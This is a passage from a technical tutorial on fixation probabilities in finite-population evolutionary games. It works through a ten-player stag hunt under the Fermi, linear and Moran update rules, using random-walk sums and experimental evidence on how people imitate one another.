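# Fixation probabilities under pairwise comparison: exact answers from one-dimensional random walks

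## Two strategies in a finite population

In evolutionary game theory, the fixation probability of a strategy is the chance that it spreads from its current users to every member of a finite population. When players copy one another and never invent new strategies, one of the competing strategies eventually disappears, and it can't return because no one is left to copy it from. With only two strategies, the process is a random walk along a line, and the fixation probability can be calculated exactly in a small spreadsheet.

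John Maynard Smith and George Price founded evolutionary game theory in the 1970s by replacing the perfectly rational player of classical game theory with a population in which successful strategies spread. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009) describes two interpretations of such models. In the genetic interpretation, individuals inherit their strategies, and successful individuals leave more offspring. In the cultural interpretation, individuals imitate others who are doing well, which takes very little intelligence. The imitation models here use the cultural interpretation, though much of the mathematics came from genetics.

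The population has N players, of whom j use strategy A and the other N − j use strategy B, so the fraction of A-players is x = j/N.

### Payoffs and the kinds of game

Players meet in pairs. The game is symmetric, meaning that a player's payoff depends only on the two strategies that meet and not on who plays which role, so four numbers describe it completely:

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
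| A earns | a | b |
| B earns | c | d |

If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, an A-player earns on average f_A = ax + b(1 − x), and a B-player earns f_B = cx + d(1 − x). Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of A:

f_A − f_B = (a − b − c + d)x − (d − b)

This is a straight line in x, and the type of game depends on whether and how the line crosses zero between x = 0 and x = 1. The crossing point, where both strategies earn the same, is the interior equilibrium:

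x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d)

The payoffs do not cross if a > c and b > d, because strategy A then earns more whatever the mix, and A dominates B. If both inequalities are reversed, B dominates A, as in the well-known Prisoner's Dilemma. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) uses a version with a = 3, b = 1, c = 4 and d = 2, where A stands for cooperating and B for defecting. Cooperators there earn exactly one unit less than defectors at every x. The formula for x* is no use when one strategy dominates, because it gives a number outside the interval from 0 to 1 or, as in this example, requires dividing by zero.

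In a coordination game a > c and d > b, so each strategy is the best reply to itself. The line rises through zero at x*, and A has the higher payoff only once enough other players have adopted it. In a coexistence game a < c and b > d, and the line falls through zero, so whichever strategy is rare has the advantage. The usual example is the Snowdrift game, where the best reply is to do the opposite of the other player. With a = 3, b = 2, c = 4 and d = 1, its two strategies have equal payoffs at x* = 0.5.

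The degenerate case a = c and b = d, in which the strategies earn the same payoff at every x, is also essential as a baseline.

### The stag hunt with ten players

The example used throughout is a coordination game called the stag hunt. Hunting stag (strategy A) takes two. A stag hunter earns 5 when paired with another stag hunter and 0 otherwise. Hunting hare (strategy B) needs no partner and always earns 2. So a = 5, b = 0 and c = d = 2, which gives

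x* = (2 − 0)/(5 − 0 − 2 + 2) = 0.4

With N = 10, the two strategies break even when exactly four players hunt stag. Since f_A = 5x and f_B = 2, each additional stag hunter raises the payoff of hunting stag by half a unit:

| Stag hunters (j) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag earns | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Hare earns | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
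| Advantage of stag | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The first column gives a lone stag hunter a payoff of 0.5, although it has nobody to hunt with and ought to earn 0. This is because Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz (2018), in *Mean-potential law in evolutionary games*, compute payoffs directly from the fraction x, which in effect lets a player draw itself as an opponent one time in N. Traulsen and colleagues exclude such self-play. Under their convention, a stag hunter meets j − 1 others among nine possible partners and earns 5(j − 1)/9, so the break-even point moves from j = 4 to j = 4.6. The shift is 0.6 of a player for any N, so it matters in a population of ten but hardly matters in a population of a thousand. Comparing numbers across papers therefore requires checking which convention each one uses. The calculations here follow Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz, which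 puts the equilibrium exactly on a population state.

### What an infinite population would do

The traditional model of a game like this assumes a population so large that chance averages out. The fraction of A-players then follows the replicator equation, which for two strategies reads

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_A − f_B)

The last factor sets the direction of change, so the strategy with the higher payoff becomes more common. The factor x(1 − x) is largest when the two strategies are equally common and zero when everyone plays the same one, because then there is no other strategy to imitate. Traulsen and Hauert point out that the equation arises when individuals copy better-performing behaviour with a probability proportional to the expected gain.

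For the stag hunt the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5x − 2). At x = 0.3 the right-hand side is −0.105 and stag hunting declines; at x = 0.5 it is +0.125 and stag hunting grows. The sign changes at x = 0.4, so a population that starts below 0.4 ends up all hare and one that starts above it ends up all stag. A population at exactly 0.4 would stay there, but the smallest disturbance would send it toward all hare or all stag, so the equilibrium is unstable.

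Stag hunting takes over from 60 percent of the starting points in the interval, and hare hunting from 40 percent. Game theorists call the strategy with the larger share risk dominant. But a single stag hunter among nine hare hunters starts at x = 0.1, where the replicator equation predicts that stag hunting is certain to die out.

In a dominance game, the better strategy takes over from any mixed starting population. In a coexistence game, x* is stable and both strategies persist forever.

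### Why a finite population must end all A or all B

None of these predictions is quite right for ten players. When one player at a time reconsiders, j rises by one, falls by one or stays the same, partly by chance. A player may copy someone who is doing worse, so a lone stag hunter might, against the odds, win over a second and a third. From the fifth onwards, the payoffs favour stag.

The process must also end. From any mixed state of the ten-player population, one of the two ends, j = 0 or j = 10, is at most five steps away. As long as copying has some chance of going either way, the population has a positive probability of moving straight to that end. Let ε be the smallest of these probabilities over all mixed states. In every stretch of five rounds, a mixed population has at least a chance ε of reaching an end, so the chance that it is still mixed after m stretches is at most (1 − ε)^m,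 which shrinks to zero as m grows.

The argument does not depend on the payoffs, so it also covers coexistence games, where it contradicts the replicator equation. Traulsen and colleagues analyzed a Snowdrift game with twenty players, for which the infinite-population model predicts a permanent mixture. At one moderate strength of selection, populations that began with anywhere from a quarter to three quarters cooperators ended up all cooperators about 15 percent of the time, and all defectors otherwise. The replicator equation is still useful for such games because fixation can take a very long time. According to Traulsen and Hauert, the average time to fixation in a coexistence game grows exponentially with population size, so a large population may well look like a stable mixture on any practical timescale.

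A state can be final only because the model has no mutation. If players occasionally tried a strategy at random, a lost strategy could return.

### The gambler's ruin

An old model in probability theory has the same structure. Two gamblers have N coins between them, and the first holds j. Each round they toss a coin, and the loser gives the winner one of his coins. They play until one of them has all N.

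The first gambler's holding is a Markov chain, meaning that the chances for the next round depend only on the current state and not on how the game got there. The states 0 and N are absorbing, so once the holding reaches either of them, it stays there. Because only one coin changes hands at a time, the chain is a birth-death chain, a Markov chain on the whole numbers that never moves by more than one in one step.

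The number of A-players corresponds to the number of coins the first gambler holds, and the probability that she wins everything, starting from j coins, becomes the fixation probability ρ_j. Two common cases have their own symbols: ρ_A is the probability that one A-player takes over a population of N − 1 B-players, and ρ_B is the probability that one B-player takes over a population of N − 1 A-players. The main difference from the casino is that the odds in a game like the stag hunt change with the state. The toss is weighted against the gambler when she holds one, two or three coins, fair when she holds four, and weighted in her favour when she holds five or more.

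The one-step restriction makes exact answers possible. The statistician Patrick Moran explained that to reach a higher state, the system has to pass through every state in between, so a long journey breaks up into short ones that are each fairly easy to analyse. The Wright–Fisher process, a standard model in genetics, lacks this property because it redraws the whole population each generation, so j can jump anywhere. Traulsen and Hauert note that its fixation probabilities can't be calculated exactly in this way.

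### The neutral mutant

One fixation probability needs no calculation at all. Suppose the strategies earn the same in every state, so that the labels A and B make no difference to who copies whom. Give each of the N players a private colour, and let a player who copies another take on that player's colour as well. By the argument above, one colour eventually covers the whole population. Nothing distinguishes the colours at the start, so each has the same chance of being the one that wins, and that chance is 1/N. A single mutant carries one colour out of N. Its strategy therefore takes over with probability

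ρ_A = 1/N

If j players start with strategy A, then A takes over whenever one of their j colours does. Each colour has a 1/N chance, so A takes over with probability j/N. A fair gambling game gives the same answer. The gambler's average holding never changes, so the j coins she starts with must equal N times her probability of finishing with all N coins.

The casino version is slightly more general because it allows the chance of a change to vary between rounds. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, works out the neutral case of Moran's genetic model, where the chance of gaining an A-individual is j(N − j)/N² and the chance of losing one is the same. With N = 10, each chance is 0.25 at j = 5 but only 0.09 at j = 1, so when there is a single mutant, the population stays the same in 82 percent of rounds. These rounds affect how long fixation takes but not each type's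 probability of fixation.

For ten players, the benchmark 1/N is 0.1. Selection favours a mutant strategy that takes over more often than that and opposes one that takes over less often. A small fixation probability does not necessarily mean that a strategy is bad. In a population of a thousand, a mutant that takes over one time in two hundred does so five times as often as it would by chance. In the stag hunt, the payoffs are against a lone stag hunter but favour stag hunting once there are more than four stag hunters. The replicator equation cannot be used to find whether a lone stag hunter's chance of taking over is above or below 0.1, which depends on how strongly payoff differences influence the players who copy.

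### From genes to imitation

Moran proposed his model in 1958 to describe genes, and it involved no game. A population consists of N individuals, each carrying one of two variants of a gene. At each step a random individual dies and a new one replaces it. The probability that the new individual carries a given variant equals that variant's share of the population just before the death. A few years later, Moran's *Some general results on random walks, with genetic applications* presented the model again as one instance of a random walk between neighbouring states. Geneticists can add selection by giving one variant a fixed reproductive advantage, which corresponds to a gambler whose coin has the same bias in every round.

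In 2004, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, let the reproductive advantage depend on game payoffs, and so on the current mix of strategies. They wanted to explain how cooperation gets started. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population that always defects resists a few newcomers playing tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then repeat the other player's last move), because the newcomers do worse until their share passes x*, which the paper calls an invasion barrier. With the paper's payoffs and ten rounds per encounter, the barrier is 1/17, or about 6 percent. A single tit-for-tat player never crosses it in an infinite population but sometimes does in a finite one, and Nowak and colleagues found that in populations of intermediate size it does so with probability greater than 1/N. They then made this benchmark part of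 a definition of evolutionary stability for finite populations, ESS_N.

Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, developed the model further and showed how much population size can matter. In one of their coordination games, with payoffs fixed at a = 2.9, b = 1.8, c = 2.2 and d = 2, a lone A-player's fixation probability is above the neutral benchmark when the population has between 10 and 76 members, and below it in smaller and larger populations.

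The version used here dates from 2006, when Traulsen and colleagues replaced births and deaths with pairwise comparison. Two randomly chosen players compare payoffs, and one adopts the other's strategy with a probability that depends on the difference. A single parameter adjusts the model from pure chance to near-certain copying of the player with the higher payoff, a range that the 2004 model could not cover. In one test case, a stag hunt with twenty players, the fixation probabilities they derived agreed closely with the results of 10,000 simulated populations for each starting point. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) still lists the rule, under the name Fermi imitation dynamics, among the commonly used ways to model an evolving population.

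## Writing the transition probabilities

Each round of pairwise comparison randomly draws a focal player and then a model player, whose strategy the focal player may copy.

The number of A-players goes up by one only if a B-player is focal, an A-player is the model, and the focal player copies. N − j of the N players use B and j use A, so the probability of gaining an A-player is

T⁺_j = (N − j)/N × j/N × p(B→A)

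where p(B→A) is the probability that a B-player copies an A-player once the two have met. The number goes down by one if an A-player copies a B-player:

T⁻_j = j/N × (N − j)/N × p(A→B)

In all other rounds, the population stays as it was.

Both formulas contain the same factor, j(N − j)/N², which is the chance of the required meeting. A lone stag hunter rarely serves as a model, so gains are rare, but it is just as rarely the focal player, so losses are rare too. The factor cancels in the backward-forward ratio:

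γ_j = T⁻_j / T⁺_j = p(A→B) / p(B→A)

The meeting factor therefore can't affect who wins. The next change from state j is a gain with probability 1/(1 + γ_j) and a loss with probability γ_j/(1 + γ_j), however long the population waits for it, so the probability of reaching either end from a given state depends only on the ratios γ_j. Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz drop the factor and count only the rounds in which the state changes. Other factors shared by both probabilities also cancel. If nobody can draw themselves as a model, N² becomes N(N − 1) in both formulas. If players ignore nine comparisons out of ten, both probabilities shrink tenfold, and fixation takes ten times as long but is equally likely.

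### Three copying rules

What remains is to choose the copying probability. Let Δ be the model player's payoff minus the focal player's payoff, and Δ_max the largest difference that the game allows. Three common rules are:

| Rule | Probability of copying | Allowed w | At the strongest selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | 1/(1 + e^(−wΔ)) | any w ≥ 0 | approaches certainty for any Δ > 0 |
| Linear | 1/2 + (w/2)(Δ/Δ_max) | 0 to 1 | certain only if Δ = Δ_max |
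| Stronger wins | 1/2 + w/2 if Δ > 0, 1/2 − w/2 if Δ < 0, 1/2 if Δ = 0 | 0 to 1 | certain for any Δ > 0 |

Under all three, a player facing a model with the same payoff copies half the time. For any two players, the probabilities that each would copy the other also add up to one. If a hare hunter would copy a certain stag hunter with probability 0.4, that stag hunter would copy the hare hunter with probability 0.6.

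The Fermi rule takes its name from a function in statistical physics, where the counterpart of w is the inverse of temperature. At high temperature, noise drowns out the payoffs, and at low temperature they decide nearly everything. Its ratio is unusually simple:

γ_j = (1 + e^(−w(f_A − f_B))) / (1 + e^(w(f_A − f_B))) = e^(−w(f_A − f_B))

For the linear rule, the ratio is

γ_j = (Δ_max − w(f_A − f_B)) / (Δ_max + w(f_A − f_B))

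Under the stronger-wins rule, the ratio depends only on the sign of the payoff difference. It is (1 − w)/(1 + w) where A is ahead, (1 + w)/(1 − w) where A is behind, and 1 where the payoffs are equal. In the stag hunt with w = 0.1, the ratio is 1.222 for one, two or three stag hunters, 1 for four, and 0.818 for five or more. It is the same whether a stag hunter earns 1.5 or 0.5 less than the hare hunters.

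The rules differ most when selection is strong. Under the Fermi rule with w = 10, a lone stag hunter is about 3.3 million times as likely to switch strategies as to be copied by another player. Under the linear rule, this ratio is at most 3, reached at w = 1, because the payoff difference of 1.5 is half the maximum possible difference of 3.

The stronger-wins rule at w = 1 and the Fermi rule in the limit of infinite w both remove chance from the direction of the walk. *Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010) describes such a process as random in the time it takes but deterministic in direction. Stag hunting then dies out from any start below four players and takes over from any start above four. From exactly four, the two outcomes are equally likely. In a coexistence game, the same rule would keep the population near its equilibrium forever. The proof that a mixed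 population must eventually end does not apply here, because it assumes that copying has some chance of going either way.

### The ratios for the stag hunt

For the stag hunt with ten players, f_A − f_B = 0.5j − 2. Under the Fermi rule with w = 0.2, this gives

γ_j = exp(0.4 − 0.1j)

To compare the linear rule fairly with the Fermi rule, we choose its w so that players are equally sensitive to small payoff differences under both. Near Δ = 0, the Fermi probability rises by w/4 per unit of payoff difference, here 0.05, and the linear probability by w/(2Δ_max). Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz define Δ_max as the larger of |a − c| and |d − b|, which is the largest possible difference between two players' payoffs against the same opponent. In the stag hunt these are 3 and 2, so Δ_max = 3, and setting w/(2Δ_max) = 0.05 gives w = 0.3 for the linear rule.

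| Stag hunters (j) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of stag | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| γ_j, Fermi, w = 0.2 | 1.350 | 1.221 | 1.105 | 1.000 | 0.905 | 0.819 | 0.741 | 0.670 | 0.607 |
| γ_j, linear, w = 0.3 | 1.353 | 1.222 | 1.105 | 1.000 | 0.905 | 0.818 | 0.739 | 0.667 | 0.600 |

A loss is about 1.35 times as likely as a gain with one stag hunter and about 0.6 times as likely with nine. The two rows differ by at most about 1 percent. The linear rule gives ratios slightly farther from 1 in both directions, and the gap grows roughly with the cube of the payoff difference, so it is largest at j = 9.

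### The Moran process

In Moran's process, no two players compare payoffs. With selection, an individual's chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness. Writing F_A and F_B for the fitness of each type, the probabilities are

T⁺_j = jF_A / (jF_A + (N − j)F_B) × (N − j)/N

T⁻_j = (N − j)F_B / (jF_A + (N − j)F_B) × j/N

The ratio of the two probabilities is γ_j = F_B/F_A, so its value depends on how payoffs turn into fitness. The 2004 game version uses the linear formula F = 1 − w + wf, which mixes a background fitness of 1 with the payoff f. With w = 0.2, hare hunters have a fitness of 1.2 and a lone stag hunter has 0.9, so γ_1 = 1.333, close to the Fermi value. But at j = 9, the ratio is 0.706, compared with 0.607 under Fermi.

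The linear formula also makes the level of payoffs matter. Adding 10 points to every player's payoff changes nothing under the Fermi rule, because the payoff differences stay the same. In the Moran process, it lowers γ_1 from 1.333 to 1.103, because a gap of 1.5 points matters less when all payoffs are higher. The Moran process also requires fitness to be positive. Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Pairwise comparison and selection temperature in evolutionary game dynamics*, call this an inconvenient restriction and count the freedom to use any payoffs, positive or negative, as a major advantage of pairwise comparison.

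Both problems disappear if fitness is an exponential function of payoff, F = e^(wf). Then

γ_j = e^(wf_B) / e^(wf_A) = e^(−w(f_A − f_B))

which is exactly the Fermi ratio, for every game, every state and every w. The Moran process with exponential fitness therefore has the same fixation probabilities as Fermi imitation, even though one is a model of birth and death and the other a model of copying. Their speeds differ. In the stag hunt with one stag hunter and w = 0.2, the Moran probabilities of a gain and a loss are 0.068 and 0.092, while the Fermi probabilities are 0.038 and 0.052. Both pairs have the ratio 1.350.

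Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?*, proved that this match is unique. Their argument starts with games whose payoffs, and therefore the ratio γ, are the same in every state. A mutant's fixation probability falls steadily as γ rises, so two processes give the same probability only if they have the same γ. The fitness ratio of two types must therefore equal the ratio of the two copying probabilities. If copying depends only on payoff differences, the fitness ratio must too, so fitness must be an exponential function of payoff. If the copying probabilities in the two directions also add up to one, the copying rule must be the Fermi rule.

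Linear fitness has no such counterpart among rules based on payoff differences, but it does have one among rules that use the payoffs themselves. Under that rule, the focal player copies with a probability equal to the model's share of the pair's combined fitness. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) similarly links the rules by showing that a comparison of fitnesses becomes the Fermi rule when fitness is exponential, and the linear rule when selection is also weak. When selection is weak, the distinctions matter little, because changing the fitness or copying function has the same effect as rescaling w, as Huang, Chen and Wang (2018) found in *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics*.

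### Conventions that change the numbers

Two papers can use the same game, rule and w and still get different answers, often because of choices that each mentions only briefly.

Players can compare either their average payoff per game or their total payoff. In 2006 Traulsen and colleagues used totals over all N − 1 opponents. A difference in totals is N − 1 times the difference in averages, so a given w acts N − 1 times as strongly with totals. Their Snowdrift game with twenty players and a selection strength of 0.05 corresponds to w = 0.95 with average payoffs. Confusing the two is easy and can cause large errors. Without self-play, a lone stag hunter totals 0 over nine games and each hare hunter totals 18. Putting these totals into the Fermi rule with w = 0.2 gives γ_1 = 36.6, while the averages give 1.49. With totals, a fixed w also means stronger selection in larger populations, which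 matters when comparing different values of N.

Self-play matters less, but its effect is still noticeable in a population of ten. Excluding self-play raises every γ_j (γ_1 from 1.350 to 1.492, γ_4 from 1 to 1.069), which makes stag hunters less likely to take over from any starting point.

*Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (Hauert and Miękisz, 2018) showed that the equilibrium can move, even in an infinite population, when players who compare payoffs have also just played each other. Suppose each player has k games, one of which is always against the player it will be compared with. A stag hunter compared with a hare hunter has then wasted one hunt. In the stag hunt used here, this moves the break-even point from 0.4 to 0.4k/(k − 1). With four games each it is 0.53, so hare hunting becomes risk-dominant. With one game each, stag hunting can't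 win at all. The effect disappears as k grows.

Factors of two come from two sources, and only one of them affects the fixation probabilities. In some descriptions, two players meet and one replaces the other, with probability p in one direction and 1 − p in the other. Taken literally, this means that every meeting between an A-player and a B-player produces a change. Such meetings occur with probability 2j(N − j)/N², because either player could be drawn first. Compared with the focal-and-model version, T⁺ and T⁻ both double, fixation takes half as long, and γ_j stays the same. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) also reports a factor of two between the neutral fixation times of the Moran and Fermi processes.

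The other factor of two is in the linear rule and does change the odds. Traulsen and Hauert print the rule with w where the version above has w/2. With w = 0.3, this would raise γ_1 in the stag hunt from 1.353 to 1.857. It must be a misprint, since they let w go up to 1, where the formula would give probabilities as high as 1.5. Their payoff difference also has the wrong sign, so players would prefer to copy those who do worse. Hauert and Miękisz keep w/2 but don't divide by Δ_max, so the upper limit on w depends on the game. The linear rule with w = 0.3 in the table above has w = 0.1 in their notation.

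The calculations here use average payoffs, count self-play, and draw a focal player and a model separately.

### Reasons for choosing a rule

The main argument for the Fermi rule is mathematical convenience. It works for any payoffs and any selection strength, and multiplying its ratios only requires adding payoff differences. It also has the exact counterpart in genetics described above.

In an infinite population, the linear rule gives the replicator equation exactly, and w affects only the speed. The Fermi rule gives the same direction of change but replaces the payoff difference with tanh(w(f_A − f_B)/2), which levels off when the difference is large.

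The linear rule also requires fewer games. Most models assume that everyone plays many games between copying decisions, so that average payoffs are known. *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas* (2016) points out that under the linear rule it is enough to draw a focal player, a model and a third player, the adversary, and let each of the first two play one game against the adversary. In the stag hunt with w = 0.3, a hare hunter copies a stag hunter with probability 0.65 if the adversary hunts stag and 0.4 if it hunts hare. When 40 percent of the population hunts stag, the average is 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same probability that the average payoffs give. The two agree because averaging a linear function over adversaries gives the same result as applying it to the average payoffs. The Fermi rule is not linear, so this agreement fails, only slightly at w = 0.2 but badly when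 selection is strong.

The "stronger wins" rule requires even less information, since players need to know only who did better, but it treats a tiny advantage the same as a huge one.

The Moran process may not describe behaviour at all. *The Cooperation Ceiling* notes that the process has no step in which a player decides whether to accept a strategy. That suits genes, because offspring can't choose their parents, but it is a strange assumption about people.

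### How people copy

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) tried to measure the copying rule directly. They recruited 400 first-semester biology students at three German universities and divided them into 25 groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma for real money. The computer placed the players on a four-by-four grid with its edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. Each round, players made one choice, to cooperate or defect, against all four neighbours, then saw what each neighbour had done and earned. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other 10 they changed every round.

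The researchers analysed 5,760 decisions from the groups with fixed neighbours. At the start, 62 percent of choices were consistent with imitating the best performer in the neighbourhood. The share that imitation could not explain then shrank by about 4 percent per round. Players were more likely to switch when the best neighbour using the other strategy was further ahead of them, as under the Fermi and linear rules but not under stronger wins. A Fermi curve fitted to these decisions gave a selection strength of 1.20 ± 0.25. With payoffs in euros, there would be about a 77 percent chance that a player copied a neighbour who had earned one euro more. The researchers considered this selection strong enough that results derived for weak selection may not always apply.

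Two other findings fit the models less well. Cooperators and defectors followed different curves. Separate fits gave a switching probability at equal payoffs of about 53 percent for cooperators and only about 31 percent for defectors, while every rule above gives 50 percent for both. Players also switched when there was nobody with the other strategy to copy. Defectors surrounded by defectors changed to cooperation 25 percent of the time, and cooperators surrounded by cooperators changed to defection 28 percent of the time, though the second figure comes from only 45 cases. With this spontaneous switching, neither all A nor all B would be an absorbing state.

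Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the data, including the groups with changing neighbours, and found a reason to doubt the high rate of imitation. Defection almost always earned the most in a neighbourhood, so anyone who defected, for whatever reason, appeared to be copying the best performer. To correct for this, the researchers kept each player's choices but shuffled the neighbourhoods 10,000 times, which removes any real imitation. The actual players matched their best neighbour only slightly more often than the shuffled ones did, although the difference was statistically significant.

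Grujić and colleagues also found a pattern that no payoff comparison captures. When more of their neighbours had cooperated, players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again, but players who had just defected were less likely to. Both kinds of group showed this pattern and responded similarly to payoff differences.

These experiments support a gradual response to payoff differences more than any particular formula. They also tested a somewhat different rule from the one in the models. The analysis compared each player with the most successful neighbour using the other strategy, whereas pairwise comparison chooses the other player at random. The Prisoner's Dilemma also makes it hard to tell imitation from self-interest, because defection nearly always gives the higher payoff. In a stag hunt, the more successful strategy depends on the mix of strategies, which would make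 the two easier to separate. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* suggests controlling what players can find out during the game, or recording what they ask to see. A player who never looks at anyone else's payoff can't be using any of these copying rules.

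## Solving the random walk exactly

The ratios γ_j give the odds for a single change. To turn them into a chance of takeover, consider what one round can do to a population with j A-players. Afterwards it has j + 1 A-players, j − 1, or still j. Because the chain has no memory, the chance of takeover from then on depends only on the new state. Averaging over the three possibilities gives

ρ_j = T⁺_j ρ_(j+1) + T⁻_j ρ_(j−1) + (1 − T⁺_j − T⁻_j) ρ_j

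There is one such equation for every mixed state, and the values at the two ends are known: ρ_0 = 0 and ρ_N = 1. With ten players, there are nine equations in nine unknowns. A computer could solve them directly, but there is a much simpler way because each equation involves only neighbouring states.

### From one step to the whole walk

Subtracting ρ_j from both sides and collecting terms leaves

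T⁺_j (ρ_(j+1) − ρ_j) = T⁻_j (ρ_j − ρ_(j−1))

The left side is the chance of gaining an A-player times the improvement that would bring, and the right side is the chance of losing one times the damage. Dividing by T⁺_j gives a rule for the differences:

ρ_(j+1) − ρ_j = γ_j (ρ_j − ρ_(j−1))

So each additional A-player improves the odds of takeover by γ_j times as much as the one before. The first A-player raises the probability from 0 to ρ_1, the second adds γ_1ρ_1, the third adds γ_1γ_2ρ_1, and so on. With the cumulative product P_k = γ_1 × γ_2 × … × γ_k, and P_0 = 1, the pattern is

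ρ_(k+1) − ρ_k = P_k ρ_1

Adding up all N differences takes the probability from 0 to 1, so

1 = ρ_1 (P_0 + P_1 + … + P_(N−1))

This determines ρ_1, which is the same as ρ_A. Adding up only the first j differences then gives the answer for any starting point:

ρ_j = (P_0 + … + P_(j−1)) / (P_0 + … + P_(N−1))

The other single-mutant probability comes almost free. One B-player takes over a population of N − 1 A-players exactly when those A-players fail to take over, so ρ_B = 1 − ρ_(N−1). That is the last of the N differences, P_(N−1)ρ_1, and therefore

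ρ_B / ρ_A = P_(N−1)

Traulsen and Hauert derive both results in this way, and Chakraborty does the same for the sum.

We can also derive the formula more intuitively from the fair gambling game. We can represent the states as marks on a ruler, with a gap of length P_j between marks j and j + 1. From mark j, the next change moves the population up by P_j with probability 1/(1 + γ_j), or down by P_(j−1) with probability γ_j/(1 + γ_j). Since P_j = γ_jP_(j−1), the expected change in position is zero, so the walk is fair when measured by length on this ruler, even though it is biased when measured by the number of players. In a fair game, the chance of finishing at the top equals the starting position divided by the total length, which gives the formula above.

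### What the formula requires

The derivation assumes that j changes by at most one per round, that both ends are absorbing, and that j can either rise or fall from every mixed state. The odds may depend on the current state but not on the round number or on how the population reached that state.

The exact sum does not require weak selection, a large population, payoffs that are linear in j, or any particular copying rule. *Fixation of Strategies for an Evolutionary Game in Finite Populations* (Antal and Scheuring, 2006) treats the Moran process as a random walk whose hopping rates vary from site to site, and derives exact fixation probabilities for a single mutant of either strategy. *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Hindersin, Wu and colleagues, 2019) notes that the sum also covers games in which more than two players interact, and a Moran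 process in which the individuals are arranged in a ring.

The ratios at the two ends, γ_0 and γ_N, never appear. Chalub and Souza (2025) point out in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* that fitness in a population that is all A or all B can therefore take any value without affecting the result. This is useful because a payoff formula may give meaningless values for a strategy nobody is using.

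For most games, the exact answer remains a sum of N terms rather than a short formula. Antal and Scheuring thought it hopeless to look for a closed form that would cover every payoff table and population size.

### The stag hunt worked out

For the ten-player stag hunt under the Fermi rule with w = 0.2, the ratios are γ_j = exp(0.4 − 0.1j). Multiplying the first k of them gives

P_k = exp(0.35k − 0.05k²)

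Each column below adds one product to the running total. Dividing the running totals by the last one, 12.718, gives the fixation probabilities.

| Stag hunters (j) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P_(j−1) | 1.000 | 1.350 | 1.649 | 1.822 | 1.822 | 1.649 | 1.350 | 1.000 | 0.670 | 0.407 |
| Running total | 1.000 | 2.350 | 3.999 | 5.821 | 7.643 | 9.292 | 10.641 | 11.641 | 12.312 | 12.718 |
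| ρ_j | 0.079 | 0.185 | 0.314 | 0.458 | 0.601 | 0.731 | 0.837 | 0.915 | 0.968 | 1 |
| Neutral (j/N) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |

In a population of ten, a lone stag hunter takes over with probability ρ_A = 1/12.718 = 0.0786. This is only about a fifth below the neutral value of 0.1, although under the replicator equation it would have no chance. A lone hare hunter among nine stag hunters takes over with probability ρ_B = 0.407/12.718 = 0.0320, less than a third of the neutral value.

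With three stag hunters, hare hunting still has the higher payoff, 2 to 1.5. Yet stag hunting takes over with probability 0.314, slightly more than the neutral 0.3. Its disadvantage is small and disappears once one more player switches to stag, after which stag hunting has a growing advantage. The payoffs at the starting point are therefore a poor guide to which strategy will take over.

With four stag hunters, the payoffs are equal, but stag hunting fixes with probability 0.458 rather than one half. The advantage of stag at 4 + i players is the same size as its disadvantage at 4 − i, so a population starting at four is equally likely to reach zero or eight first. Stag hunting is extinct at zero and fixes from eight with probability 0.915, so its probability of fixing from four is half of 0.915, or 0.458.

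The same sum works for every other rule, with its own ratios in place of the Fermi ones:

| Process | ρ_A | ρ_B |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi, w = 0.2 | 0.0786 | 0.0320 |
| Linear, w = 0.3 | 0.0785 | 0.0314 |
| Stronger wins, w = 0.1 | 0.0795 | 0.0533 |
| Moran, linear fitness, w = 0.2 | 0.0773 | 0.0452 |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The Fermi and linear rules, matched for small payoff differences, are almost indistinguishable. The other two processes give similar values for ρ_A but noticeably higher values for ρ_B. The rules differ most when nearly everyone hunts stag, because that is where the payoff gap is widest. The products for those states are a small part of the total, so they barely affect ρ_A. But ρ_B is proportional to P_9, which includes every ratio, and it picks up all the differences. (The close match in ρ_A for the stronger-wins rule is partly luck, since w = 0.1 was only an illustrative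 value.)

Including or excluding self-play changes ρ_A more than any of these choices of rule does. Under the Fermi rule with w = 0.2, excluding self-play lowers ρ_A from 0.0786 to 0.0579 and raises ρ_B from 0.0320 to 0.0388.

### Why the Fermi rule makes the products easy

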